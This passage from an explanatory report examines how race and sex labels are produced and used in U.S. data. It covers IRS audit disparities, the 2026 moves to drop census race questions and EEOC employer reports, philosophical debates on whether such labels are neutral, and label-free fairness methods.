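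Now suppose the IRS audited 120 of the 8,000 Black taxpayers and 20 of the 2,000 others in North, and 20 of the 2,000 Black taxpayers and 40 of the 8,000 others in South. The true audit rates are 1.4% for Black taxpayers and 0.6% for others, so the gap is 0.8 points, between the two estimates. The weighted estimate is too low because the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than their neighbors with the same estimated probability of being Black. The line is too steep because both groups are audited at higher rates in the area where that probability is higher.

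If both patterns hold in the real data, the true value lies between the two estimates. Elzayn and colleagues found that both held in North Carolina, where they could match tax returns to voters who had stated their race. Applying this finding nationally assumes that the rest of the country is similar.

The researchers estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income workers. Black taxpayers made about 21% of those claims but accounted for about 43% of the audits of them, a disparity that differences in who claimed the credit could not explain.

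To look for a cause, the researchers simulated different rules for choosing returns, using data from random audits, which show how much tax people underpay whether or not the IRS would normally have selected them. Suppose one return has a 90% chance of containing a $500 error and another has a 60% chance of containing a $5,000 error. An agency trying to avoid fruitless audits would pick the first, while one trying to recover the most money would pick the second, because its expected error is $3,000 rather than $450. In the simulations, choosing returns by the total tax underpaid would not have led the IRS to audit Black claimants more often than others. Avoiding fruitless audits, concentrating on wrongly claimed credits, and limiting audits of complicated returns all tended to raise the audit rate for Black claimants.

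The simulations tie the racial gap in audits to choices that look administrative, and there is no evidence that anyone intended it. In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told senators that the agency's initial research supported the finding, and that September he said the IRS would substantially reduce mail audits of people claiming such credits. The IRS had been strictly color-blind and had no means of noticing the disparity. The researchers could estimate it only because other bodies, including the Census Bureau, had recorded race.

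### The case for dropping the categories

In *Classified* (2022), the law professor David Bernstein accepts that officials created the modern categories to enforce civil rights law, but argues that they did so with little public debate or expert advice and that the results are arbitrary. "Asian" groups Pakistanis with Koreans, who share neither a language nor a history, while "Hispanic" can cover a recent immigrant from Spain. In his account, categories that OMB had described as unsuitable for deciding eligibility soon determined who qualified for minority contracts, jobs and college places.

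When a label carries a benefit, officials have to check who claims it. The twins Philip and Paul Malone failed a Boston firefighters' exam as white applicants in 1975. They reapplied as Black in 1977, under a court-ordered hiring plan that used different cutoffs, and got the jobs. The city dismissed them in 1988, and a state judge upheld the decision the next year. The officials had considered the brothers' appearance, documents such as birth certificates, and whether the family presented itself as Black and the community accepted it as Black. The Virginia court that heard Atha Sorrells's case in the 1920s weighed much the same evidence.

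Bernstein calls his remedy the separation of race and state, on the model of church and state. If the government stops classifying people by race, it won't have to decide whether someone like Philip Malone is Black.

The Supreme Court made similar criticisms in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Chief Justice John Roberts called the universities' Asian category "plainly overbroad" because a university could fill it with East Asian students and admit no South Asians. He called "Hispanic" "arbitrary or undefined". The lawyer for North Carolina could not tell the Court how the university classified applicants from Jordan, Iraq, Iran or Egypt. Justice Neil Gorsuch, drawing on Bernstein's work, traced the categories to federal officials in the 1970s.

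Roberts's argument about categories concerned selection. A category that doesn't distinguish a Cambodian refugee's son from a Japanese executive's daughter is a poor tool for choosing a diverse class. A category too broad for that can still help detect discrimination by someone who treats everyone in it alike. The plaintiffs had used the universities' own labels to prove their case. Roberts cited the plaintiffs' figures, which showed that a Black applicant in the fourth-lowest tenth of Harvard's academic ranking had a 12.8% chance of admission, and an Asian American in the top tenth had a 12.7% chance. The ruling did not stop universities from recording race, and in August 2025 President Donald Trump directed the Education Department to collect more admissions data by race and sex to check that colleges were obeying it.

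Many scholars on the left accept Bernstein's premise but reject his conclusion. Ian Haney López, whose *White by Law* (1996) analyzes the naturalization cases, argues that judges and legislators helped to create the races they claimed to recognize, and he takes this as a reason to undo the effects. Neil Gotanda argued in 1991 that color-blind law treats race as an empty label, detached from the history that made one group poorer than another, and so protects existing advantages. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson made the same point in her dissent in the North Carolina case, writing that "deeming race irrelevant in law does not make it so in life."

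The disagreement is therefore mostly about what sustains racial division. If official categories sustain it, abolishing them should weaken it, but if unequal wealth, schooling and treatment do, abolishing the categories leaves the division in place and removes a way to see it. Both sides agree that the categories are artificial, so showing that they are cannot settle the question.

### A delayed standard

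In November 2024 the Census Bureau (2024) was preparing to use the new combined question in its American Community Survey and the 2030 census. The Trump administration then slowed the change. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* reports that OMB moved the deadline for agencies' plans from September 2025 to March 2026, and then to March 2027. Michigan Public reports that OMB also gave agencies until September 28, 2029, to change their forms, and that OMB offered no explanation.

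In December 2025, the bureau proposed using the new question in the American Community Survey in 2027. According to The Census Project's *May 2026 Census Project Update* (2026), the bureau dropped the question in its revised notice of May 14, 2026, without giving a reason. Conservatives at the Heritage Foundation had worried that the revised data could serve progressive political agendas. For now, the survey will still count people of Lebanese or Egyptian descent as white by default. Analysts who want to compare them with other white Americans have to use its separate questions on ancestry and place of birth.

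### The 2030 census

The Census Bureau went much further in September 2026, when it proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the census. The proposed rule, *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), would also exclude most noncitizens without green cards from the count that divides House seats among the states. It would bar a question on sexual orientation. No census has asked one, although the 2020 form let couples report whether they were of the same sex.

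The bureau's main argument is that the Constitution gives the census only one purpose, apportioning seats in the House, and that the count "should be colorblind" and free of questions about "immaterial personal characteristics, such as race". It also gives the practical reasons that more people might answer a shorter form and that existing government records could replace some questions, as summarized in *Race questions face new fight ahead of 2030 Census* (Contreras, 2026).

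The history partly supports the bureau. Hochschild and Powell pointed out that Congress did not need separate columns for white people to divide up seats in 1790. But the Constitution's three-fifths rule required a separate count of enslaved people, so the original census was not color-blind. The 1790 census act, which the bureau relies on for its definition of residence, also created the white columns.

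Critics expect the first harm in redistricting. Officials and courts have used census counts for individual blocks to work out whether a map splits or packs minority voters. MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organization, told the bureau that it needs reliable census data to investigate complaints and win voting rights cases. The ACLU (2026) objected that the rule would remove data needed to enforce the Voting Rights Act.

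The American Community Survey would still ask about race, but it samples only about 3.5 million addresses a year. Terri Ann Lowenthal, a former congressional census aide, told Axios, in *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions*, that its data are not "fine-grained enough" for civil rights enforcement. A rough calculation supports her for small places. If five years of the survey include 85 of a neighborhood's 1,200 residents, and half of the 85 are Hispanic, the margin of error is:

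1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 85) ≈ 11 percentage points

The real margin would be larger, because people in one household usually give the same answer. Much of this error averages out across a congressional district of three-quarters of a million people, but far less does across a school board district of a few thousand. The survey also depends on the census, because statisticians use census figures to correct for some groups responding less than others. The Insights Association's *Proposal to End Race and Ethnicity Data in 2030 Census* (2026) makes a similar complaint on behalf of market researchers, who weight their own samples to census figures.

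Health researchers also need census counts to calculate death rates. In the Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026), Vi Le and Melanie Klein note that heart disease killed about 85,000 Black and 520,000 white Americans in 2023. Those totals don't show who is at greater risk, because the two populations differ in size. Dividing by roughly 42 million Black and 195 million white residents gives about 202 and 267 deaths per 100,000, but this comparison is also misleading because white Americans are older on average. When statisticians compare people of the same age, the rate is 21% higher for Black Americans. That comparison requires population counts by race and age together. In 1896, Frederick Hoffman used the same kind of rate to argue that Black Americans were doomed. His conclusion did not follow from the data, but his critics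 needed the data to show where he went wrong.

Brookings argues in *The Trump administration wants to eliminate census questions on race* that removing the questions would harm Native American rights and funding. The formula for federal housing grants to tribes, for example, uses census counts of American Indians and Alaska Natives. In principle the government could use tribal enrollment instead, which would fit the Supreme Court's view of tribal membership as political rather than racial. But enrollment lists leave out many people who live in tribal areas and use tribal services, and some still rely on the fractions of Indian blood that the Dawes Commission recorded.

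Dropping the question would also make it harder to check the census itself. The bureau estimated that its 2020 count missed 5.6% of American Indians on reservations, 5.0% of Hispanic people and 3.3% of Black people, and overcounted non-Hispanic white people by 1.6%. It calculated each group's rate by comparing the census with a separate survey. MALDEF expects the new rule to worsen the Latino undercount, a change that would be hard to measure without racial labels.

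The bureau might still produce racial statistics from other agencies' records. Contreras reports that civil rights advocates fear this would let the government decide people's race for them, and that the bureau has not explained whether these records would replace people's own answers. The result might resemble the old practice of enumerators judging people's race more than it would a color-blind census. That would depend largely on the records, since some contain answers that people gave earlier and others contain a clerk's guess.

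The public comment period closed on November 2, 2026, after the bureau extended it by about three weeks. Contreras cites an analysis of 52,424 comments that found 86% were opposed, though people who write to an agency are not a representative sample of the public. The bureau had not finalized the rule by early December. It must report its planned topics to Congress by April 1, 2027. New York's attorney general has said she is exploring a lawsuit, and a president who takes office in 2029 could try to reverse the change.

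### The end of the employer reports

The EEOC moved faster, voting 2–1 on July 21, 2026, to propose ending the reports. According to CUPA-HR (2026), an association of university personnel officers, the proposal covers six reports, including those for unions and for state and local governments. The commission had not opened the usual collection that spring, and on December 8 it voted 2–1 to end the requirement for large companies.

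The commission's majority called the data unnecessary for enforcement and too costly to collect. It also argued that the reports might end up "promoting, rather than reducing, discrimination", because companies that see an imbalance may wrongly think they can correct it by favoring people of one race or sex. Andrea Lucas, the commission's chair, told NPR that this had happened after the murder of George Floyd in 2020, when companies published their figures and some paid managers to meet diversity targets. She thinks only a company's lawyers and personnel staff should know its racial makeup. At the December meeting, she said the reports raise serious constitutional concerns.

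Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, replied, "Erasing data won't erase discrimination." Karla Gilbride, the commission's general counsel under President Joe Biden, told NPR that the reports had let staff see quickly which employers deserved attention. Lucas answers that investigators can still subpoena the same figures. Employment Law Worldview (2026) expects the commission to use subpoenas in narrower cases and notes that state and local reporting laws remain in force.

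Investigators can use a subpoena when they already suspect an employer, but an annual report can give them their first reason for suspicion. Olson and Savage (2026), in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, report that the commission receives more than 88,000 complaints a year, which it will still receive without the annual reports. It is most likely to miss cases in which rejected applicants never found out whom the employer hired instead.

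Lucas's account of the harm is plausible for some companies, since a manager with a bonus for meeting a racial target has an incentive to break the law. But the commission could pursue such companies with the reports still in place. The best evidence on hiring at large firms also suggests that, on average, they discriminate against Black applicants. In the experiment that Patrick Kline and his co-authors ran between 2019 and 2021, applicants with typically Black names got fewer replies, although companies of that size had to file the reports. The experiment covered only first replies to applications, so it can't rule out favoritism in promotions or in later years.

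### Testing whether removal helps

A label can disappear from two places, the decision and the records of whoever checks it. Much of the argument over color-blindness confuses them.

| | Auditor has the label | Auditor lacks the label |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision-maker knows the person's race or sex** | Large employers until 2026 | Large employers now, unless the commission subpoenas the data |
| **Decision-maker does not** | Anonymous job applications in a monitored trial | IRS audits before the 2023 estimates |

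Ending the employer reports deprives auditors of demographic labels, but managers can still see applicants and categorize them. The change could therefore reduce discrimination only indirectly, for instance by making managers think less about race.

Hiding a label from decision-makers can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. In a French trial, Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon randomly removed names and other identifying details from job applications sent to about 1,000 firms. Anonymity widened the gap in interview rates between candidates from immigrant families or poor neighborhoods and other candidates by about 11 percentage points. The firms had volunteered, and many had apparently been making allowances for the disadvantaged candidates, so a random sample of employers might have behaved differently. The researchers could detect the effect only because the employment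 service still knew who the candidates were.

Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr found a different side effect when New Jersey and New York City stopped employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. They sent about 15,000 fictitious applications before and after the bans. At employers that had to remove the question, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the bans and 43% more afterward. The most likely explanation is that some employers, unable to see whether applicants had a record, guessed from their race. The bans removed information about criminal records, not race, but the result shows that people may replace missing information with a stereotype.

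France generally bars official statistics on race. In 2019, Lincoln Quillian and colleagues combined 97 hiring experiments from nine countries in Europe and North America and found the most discrimination in France. The lack of statistics alone can't explain this result, because the countries differ in many other ways. But the result does count against the idea that a state can end discrimination by declining to record race.

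Evidence from American employers partly supports Lucas. Conrad Miller used EEO-1 reports to follow workplaces that became federal contractors, which required them to adopt affirmative action plans. Five years later, the Black share of their staff had risen by an average of 0.8 percentage points, and it kept growing after they stopped being contractors. Miller could follow companies after their contracts ended because the larger ones still had to file the reports. Racial reporting combined with enforcement pressure therefore changes whom companies hire, but Miller's data can't show how much of the change came from ending discrimination against Black applicants and how much from favoring them.

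A better test of the 2026 decision would compare states. California still requires large private employers to report pay by race and sex to the state. Researchers could send matched applications to companies there and in states with no such rule, before and after the federal reports ended, and compare how the racial gap in replies changed. If the gap against Black applicants grew more where all reporting had stopped, that would support Kotagal. If companies had been favoring Black applicants and stopped, that would support Lucas. Counting complaints would not distinguish the two, because complaints could fall either because there is less discrimination or because victims are less likely to discover it.

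The experiment would have to be enormous. It has eight groups of applications (two races, two sets of states and two periods). If about a quarter of applications get a reply, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change in the gap is:

8 × 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ (0.01 ÷ 2.8)² ≈ 118,000

That makes more than 900,000 applications, about eleven times as many as Kline and his co-authors sent. A smaller experiment could miss a change that affected thousands of workers, so finding no change would be weak evidence that none had occurred. Linked tax and census records could provide much larger samples, with earnings and promotions as well as replies. But researchers would need a racial label for each worker, and the census may no longer provide one for people who first enter the records after 2030.

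## Does a history of exclusion make a label non-neutral?

The critics' argument runs in four steps:

1. American officials drew the boundaries of racial and sexual categories in order to exclude people.
2. The labels in today's datasets inherit those boundaries.
3. A measure whose boundaries serve a purpose is not neutral.
4. So the labels are not objective, and data science cannot treat them as neutral facts.

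Historical evidence can test the claims about exclusion and inheritance. The claim about purpose is philosophical, and most of the dispute depends on it.

### How far the old lines survive

It is well documented that officials drew many racial boundaries to exclude people. Virginia's assembly, for example, defined "mulatto" in the same 1705 act that barred mulattoes from office. The evidence for this purpose is weaker for other categories. Legislators did not invent the difference between men and women to keep women off juries, and historians disagree about how far officials created the homosexual as a type of person. Officials had mixed motives for the census categories, and those who wrote Directive 15 wanted a tool for enforcing civil rights law. Still, officials used all these categories to exclude people, and they often moved racial boundaries to do it.

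Ancestry did not require the racial boundaries that the United States drew. Haslanger (2019), in *Tracing the Sociopolitical Reality of Race*, contrasts hypodescent, which assigns a mixed child to the lower-status parent's race, with rules elsewhere. In Hawaii, at least before statehood, the child of a mixed couple belonged fully to both parents' races. In parts of Latin America, education and income can move a person into a whiter category.

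Datasets still use the old names for racial groups, but some of the old boundaries have changed. In 2015 the geneticist Katarzyna Bryc and her colleagues compared the DNA of about 160,000 customers of the testing company 23andMe with the races they reported. Most people with less than about 28% African ancestry described themselves as white, and most people above that line called themselves African American. Virginia's 1910 law set the line at one-sixteenth, or about 6%. People who buy DNA tests aren't typical, but so large a difference probably reflects a real change in how Americans apply the label. But the old line remains in the federal rule of 2000 for counting people of mixed race and in the versions of the Adult table that keep only White and Non-White.

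### A bad origin and a present use

Philosophers call it a genetic fallacy to reject a claim or tool merely because of its origin. Francis Galton devised the correlation coefficient in the late nineteenth century. He was also a eugenicist who, as Alex Hanna and her colleagues recount in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, used statistics to argue that Europeans were superior. That history does not make correlations false, and researchers routinely use them to document discrimination.

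This reply defeats any argument that a label is false now simply because of its origin. But a racial category consists largely of a rule for who belongs to it, while Galton's formula has no such rule and gives the same answer whatever he hoped to prove. An analyst who counts everyone with any Black ancestry as Black sorts people as Virginia's legislators wanted, even if the analyst is looking for discrimination.

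The claim that having a purpose makes a label non-neutral is also too broad. Doctors set the threshold for high blood pressure to decide whom to treat. If any purpose makes a measure non-neutral, then no measure is neutral, and the conclusion is not specific to race or sex. Critics need the narrower premise that something in the label, or in how people respond to it, continues the exclusion.

Similarly, a label that is not neutral can still be objective. A twenty-dollar bill is worth twenty dollars only because people accept it as money, but a cashier who counts it as fifty has made a mistake. A demographic label can also record a fact that depends on what people do.

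### Race and gender as ranks

Benthall and Haynes describe how a history of exclusion could make a racial label non-neutral. In their account, black and white are ranked statuses, and a cycle maintains the ranking. People assign a race to someone's body. Landlords, schools and employers then sort people by race, and the separated groups get different opportunities. People form racial categories based on the unequal results, and the cycle repeats. Benthall and Haynes therefore treat a racial label as the record of an event rather than as a trait. They acknowledge that the cycle is a simplification.

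The philosopher Sally Haslanger makes the ranking part of the definition. Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, proposes that a group is "racialized" in a given context if three conditions hold:

- Others see or imagine its members as having bodily features that suggest ancestry in a particular region.
- Prevailing beliefs treat those features as a sign that the members belong in certain social positions, which are in fact subordinate or privileged.
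- This treatment helps to keep the members in those positions.

Haslanger defines a woman similarly, as someone whom others take to have a female's role in reproduction and whom society subordinates partly for that reason. Men are the privileged counterpart. Under these definitions, Irish and Italian Americans once belonged to racialized groups but no longer do, and a society without sexual hierarchy would have females but no women. Haslanger accepts the latter as a goal of feminism.

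If race is a rank, as Haslanger defines it, a neutral measure of race makes no sense. She presents her definitions as a useful revision of our concepts rather than a report of what people already mean, so they can't serve as evidence that hierarchy is built into a column of data. The interviewer who recorded the salesman in the Adult table as Black, for example, did not ask how employers or the police treated him.

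Some females may not be disadvantaged by their sex, and Haslanger's definition does not count them as women. She replies that they aren't counterexamples, because she designed the category for studying oppression. The philosopher Jennifer Saul, in a reply also titled *Gender and Race*, suggests that ordinary speakers may not have race and gender concepts. Haslanger later summarized Saul as objecting that Haslanger's accounts are neither semantically nor politically useful. In a 2013 draft, Haslanger listed another of Saul's challenges, that race and gender are not hierarchical.

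These definitions also pose a practical problem for an auditor, who needs to assign labels before knowing the result. To label people by Haslanger's rule, the auditor must already know which groups society subordinates, and then can't use the labels to find out whether a lender or an employer is subordinating them.

### People who change with their labels

*Making Up People* (London Review of Books, 2006), by the philosopher Ian Hacking, describes another way classification can affect people. His main example is multiple personality, which psychiatrists began to diagnose more often around 1970. Early patients had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17, because patients learned what doctors expected and doctors added the new symptoms to the diagnosis. Hacking calls this mutual influence a "looping effect".

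People can argue endlessly about whether anyone had multiple personalities in 1955. Hacking thinks it is much clearer that having them became "a way to be a person" between 1955 and 1985, with its own clinics, experts, talk shows and sense of self.

Hacking calls homosexuality the famous case of people who took a classification back from the experts. Doctors had treated homosexuality as an illness since the late nineteenth century, and the gay movement later gave the category its own meaning. Something similar happened with race when student activists in California coined "Asian American" in 1968 to unite people whom the census had listed separately as Chinese, Japanese or Filipino. The government later adopted a similar category on its forms, which gave organizations a reason to form around it.

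Looping supports Benthall and Haynes's view that labels do not record fixed traits. But it weakens the argument from origins, because the people in a category can change what it means. It also complicates measurement. In *Capricious Kinds*, Laimann (2020) summarizes Hacking's view that classified people may change until the original classification is obsolete. This is another reason people can change the race they report without making a mistake.

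Hacking based his idea of looping effects mostly on psychiatric diagnoses, where patients meet the experts who classify them. Few Americans have met anyone who writes census categories, so the loop for race is probably slower and harder to detect.

### Self-identification and a new purpose

Since the 1960s, people have increasingly chosen their own answers to demographic questions, and agencies have used those answers to find discrimination. Defenders of today's labels point to this history, which shows that the categories can serve purposes other than exclusion. But the purpose depends on who is using the data, and it can change while the data stay the same, as it did when the Defense Department made diagnoses of gender dysphoria grounds for removal from the military.

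Self-identification also answers only one of the questions a researcher might ask. Hanna and her colleagues adapt a list from the sociologist Wendy Roth that distinguishes several meanings of "race".

| What the record captures | Usual source | Suitable uses |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | An open question about how people see themselves | Voting, friendships, attitudes |
| Self-classification | Boxes on a form | Population change, disease rates |
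| Observed race | A judgment by an interviewer or annotator | Discrimination, policing |
| Reflected race | A question about what race others think one is | Perceived discrimination |
| Phenotype | Skin tone, hair, facial features | Discrimination, access to services |

A man might write "Dominican" in answer to an open question, mark "Some other race" on a form, and look Black to a police officer. All three descriptions can be correct, but using his answer on the form would misclassify him in a study of police stops, as would using the officer's perception in a study of voting.

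How researchers measure race affects their results. Junia Howell and Michael Emerson, whose work Hanna and her colleagues cite, compared five ways of measuring race. A five-category measure based on self-identification explained more of the variation in Americans' income, housing and health than the others did. This is evidence for keeping conventional categories in studies of inequality, whatever their history.

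Hanna and colleagues propose a "critical race methodology" that keeps racial labels. They ask researchers to justify their categories, collect more than one measure where possible, and begin with the experiences of the people a system harms. They also want researchers to study racism directly, and cite as an example Rashida Richardson's review of predictive policing, which uses past police records to forecast crime. In nine of the thirteen places she examined, the software had used data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. Her team could raise that concern without first calculating error rates by race.

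### Whether ancestry labels track biology

Some philosophers and geneticists reply that racial labels capture real biological groups, whatever the motives of the people who first defined them. Much of this debate concerns a 1972 study in which the geneticist Richard Lewontin compared 17 genetic markers, such as blood groups, in populations around the world. About 85% of the variation lay among individuals within the same population, about 8% between populations of the same race, and about 6% between races. Lewontin concluded that racial classification had virtually no genetic significance.

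In 2003 the statistician A. W. F. Edwards accepted the figure and rejected the conclusion. Suppose 30% of people in one population and 70% in another carry a certain variant, and the populations are equal in size. The share of the variation that lies within populations is:

(0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5) = 84%

A guess at a person's population from this single variant will be wrong 30% of the time. If there are many such variants, each inherited independently, and the guess depends on whether the person carries most of them, the error falls to about 8% with 11 variants, under 3% with 21, and less than one in 10,000 with 101. Each variant still has 84% of its variation within populations. Lewontin had measured one marker at a time, but the information about ancestry is in the combination.

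Edwards's mathematics is correct, but it works for almost any two populations. If the shares are 45% and 55%, so that 99% of the variation lies within populations, about 370 variants give the same accuracy as 21 did before. In 2008 John Novembre and his colleagues used about 200,000 variants to place half of a sample of Europeans within 310 kilometers of their reported origin. People don't conclude from this that French-speaking and German-speaking Swiss are separate races. Sorting people accurately shows that populations differ, but someone still has to decide which differences to call "race".

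The philosopher Quayshawn Spencer argues that the five races of Directive 15, as revised in 1997, are names for five populations found in genetic data, so American race talk refers to something biologically real. He draws on a 2002 study in which Noah Rosenberg and his colleagues analyzed 377 genetic markers from 1,056 people in 52 populations. Their software divides a sample into as many clusters as the user requests. With five requested, the clusters corresponded roughly to Africa, to Europe with western and southern Asia, to East Asia, to Oceania, and to the Americas. Spencer does not claim that the groups differ in intelligence or character.

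The genetic clusters match Directive 15's categories closely but imperfectly. Most South Asians fall in the same cluster as Europeans, while Directive 15, partly because of lobbying, groups them with East Asians. Spencer can reply that a name may refer to a population even if the official description gets some members wrong. The number five is harder to defend. When Rosenberg's team asked for six clusters, the sixth consisted mainly of the Kalash, a small group in northern Pakistan. The software's output gives no reason to apply the word "race" to the division into five rather than the division into six. In her 2019 essay, Haslanger objects that Spencer gives too much weight to the government's categories and too little to the many other roles race plays in American life.

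Other philosophers define race by appearance and descent. Haslanger discusses Michael Hardimon's account, which defines a race as a group with distinctive visible features, shared ancestry and a common geographic origin. Joshua Glasgow replies that human appearance varies gradually and doesn't divide into such groups, so there are no races and statements about them are false. Haslanger agrees about appearance, but she thinks we would lose too much by calling all talk of race false. We would need a new explanation for every pattern that race now helps to explain, from segregated housing to unequal health.

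The philosopher Michael Root gives a constructivist explanation of racial differences in health. He cites figures in which Black Americans were seven times as likely as white Americans to die of tuberculosis and twice as likely to die of diabetes. On his account, race affects income, housing and medical care, which affect the body, so a racial label can predict disease reliably even if there are no biological races. Hacking (2005), in *Why race still matters*, denies that races are essentially different kinds of people but accepts that they are statistically useful classes for some diseases, and he warns that racists will exploit this.

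Even if Spencer is right, his argument supports a claim about populations, but a dataset contains the answers that individuals or clerks gave. In Bryc's data, people who called themselves African American had 73% African and 24% European ancestry on average, and both figures varied widely between individuals.

### An accurate measure of what?

The dispute is easier to settle after specifying what the label is supposed to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this approach from the social sciences to computer science. The paper distinguishes a construct, such as a patient's need for care, from the data used as a proxy for it.

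One program that chose patients for extra medical help used the predicted cost of care to represent need. Black patients had cost less than equally sick white patients because they had received less care, so only 18% of the patients the program selected were Black. Ziad Obermeyer and his colleagues, who discovered the problem in 2019, estimated that the share would have been about 47% without it. The program did not use race. The researchers found the bias by comparing patients' recorded race with their health, so they used a label with a history of exclusion to find a fault in a measure that looked neutral.

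Jacobs and Wallach first ask whether a measure is reliable, meaning that it gives the same result when what it measures has not changed. They then divide construct validity into seven aspects: whether the measure looks plausible, whether it covers the whole concept, whether it agrees with other good measures of the same thing, whether it accidentally captures something else, whether it predicts what it should, whether it supports well-founded hypotheses about the concept, and how its use affects people. Each is a matter of degree. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the framework to language models that grade other models' work.

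Jacobs and Wallach leave out agreement between raters, which they consider less relevant to quantitative methods. It is essential for demographic labels, since the rater may be a police officer, a relative or three strangers looking at a photograph. When rater agreement is included, the evidence already described supports different conclusions about the same racial label.

| What someone uses the label to measure | Relevant comparison | Result |
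|---|---|---|
| How others classify the person | Police entries against Census Bureau records | Usually agree for Black and white people, much less often for others |
| Genetic ancestry | DNA estimates against the race people report | Informative about averages, imprecise for individuals |
| Culture | Languages, religions and histories within a category | Poor for broad groups such as "Asian" |
| Medical risk | The label against a direct measurement, such as body composition | Often loses most of its value once the direct measurement is available |

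This suggests that a racial label can accurately measure how someone classified a person but be a poor measure of that person's genes, culture or risk. A network's score of 0.97 for predicting race from an X-ray does not make the label a good measure of any of these. An audit can be sound even if race is not a natural category, because a bank's auditor needs a good record of whom the bank sees as Black.

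The position is less reassuring than it may seem, because few datasets state whose classification they contain, and a person's own answer is only a proxy for how a bank perceives them. It also leaves a disagreement about consequences, since Haslanger could accept every row of the table and still argue that recording ranks helps to preserve them.

### The dilemma and a way around it

That concern is one side of the dilemma that Benthall and Haynes describe, in which ignoring race preserves inequality and using it strengthens the categories. The IRS's color-blind audits are strong evidence that ignoring race can preserve inequality, but the evidence that using race strengthens the categories is weaker. In a 2013 experiment by Jo Phelan, Bruce Link and Naumi Feldman, Americans who read a news story linking race to a genetic risk of heart attack became more likely to believe in essential racial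 differences. That supports the worry, but the story attached a genetic explanation to the label. A table of audit rates by race includes no such explanation, so the experiment gives little reason to think that publishing the table would have the same effect.

Benthall and Haynes propose to escape the dilemma by looking for segregation itself. The usual measure of segregation needs racial labels from the start:

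D = ½ × Σ |wᵢ ÷ W − bᵢ ÷ B|

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of white and Black residents in neighborhood i, and W and B are the totals for the city. If a city has two neighborhoods, one with 80 white and 20 Black residents and the other with 20 white and 80 Black residents, D is 0.6. This means that 60% of either group would have to move for both neighborhoods to have the same racial mix.

The proposed alternative uses unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabeled data. The analyst lists features that influence how Americans assign race, such as skin tone, class and national origin, and adds them up for each neighborhood. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, then finds the combination of features that varies most between neighborhoods. Each person gets a score on that combination, and a cutoff divides people into groups. These groups replace the protected attribute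 A in the fairness tests. Benthall and Haynes also sketch a version that uses social connections instead of neighborhoods.

An invented city shows how this would work.

| Neighborhood | Residents with dark skin | Residents with low incomes | Residents with a foreign-born parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 90% | 60% | 10% |
| East | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| South | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| West | 20% | 30% | 10% |

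The method gives dark skin a weight of about 0.91 and low income a weight of 0.40. Having a foreign-born parent gets zero because it does not vary between neighborhoods. A dark-skinned resident therefore scores at least 0.91, and a light-skinned one at most 0.40. A cutoff of 0.5 reproduces the color line, even though no one entered race as a variable.

If the columns for skin and income are swapped, so that the city separates rich from poor more sharply than dark from light, the weights swap too. A dark-skinned accountant with a good income then scores 0.40 and joins the same group as her light-skinned colleagues. If a lender rejects her because of her color, an audit using these groups will compare her with the wrong people and may miss the discrimination.

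Benthall and Haynes published this design without implementing or testing it. They acknowledge that its groups might not match recognized races and suggest collecting racial labels to find out, so showing that the method could replace the old categories would require using them at least once. They think a mismatch could be useful because it might reveal discrimination against a group that nobody had named. They also admit that the design's effect on racial politics is only a hypothesis, which might take a long-term study to test.

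The method depends on residential separation, so it can detect only some kinds of exclusion. Wang points out that American neighborhoods are often segregated by race but not by gender. Men and women usually share households, so adding a column for sex to the table would change almost nothing, and the method would miss a lender who refused women. It could also miss discrimination against gay people in cities where they are spread across neighborhoods.

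Hanna and colleagues agree with Benthall and Haynes's diagnosis but reject this remedy. Employers and police officers act on race as they understand it, so a substitute for race misses what an auditor needs to measure. Groups that make sense for housing may not make sense for prisons or schools. Hanna and colleagues also expect people to interpret the new groups as races, as many customers of genetic testing companies do with their ancestry results. The method would then create new racial categories, with boundaries set by the analyst's choice of features and cutoff.

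In 2020 Preethi Lahoti and colleagues at Google tested another way of doing without labels. They trained a model alongside a second one that looked for types of people the first handled badly and gave them more weight. The method did not search for segregation or use race or sex in training, and it usually improved results for the worst-served group. The researchers used the race and sex columns of datasets including Adult and COMPAS to check whether it worked.
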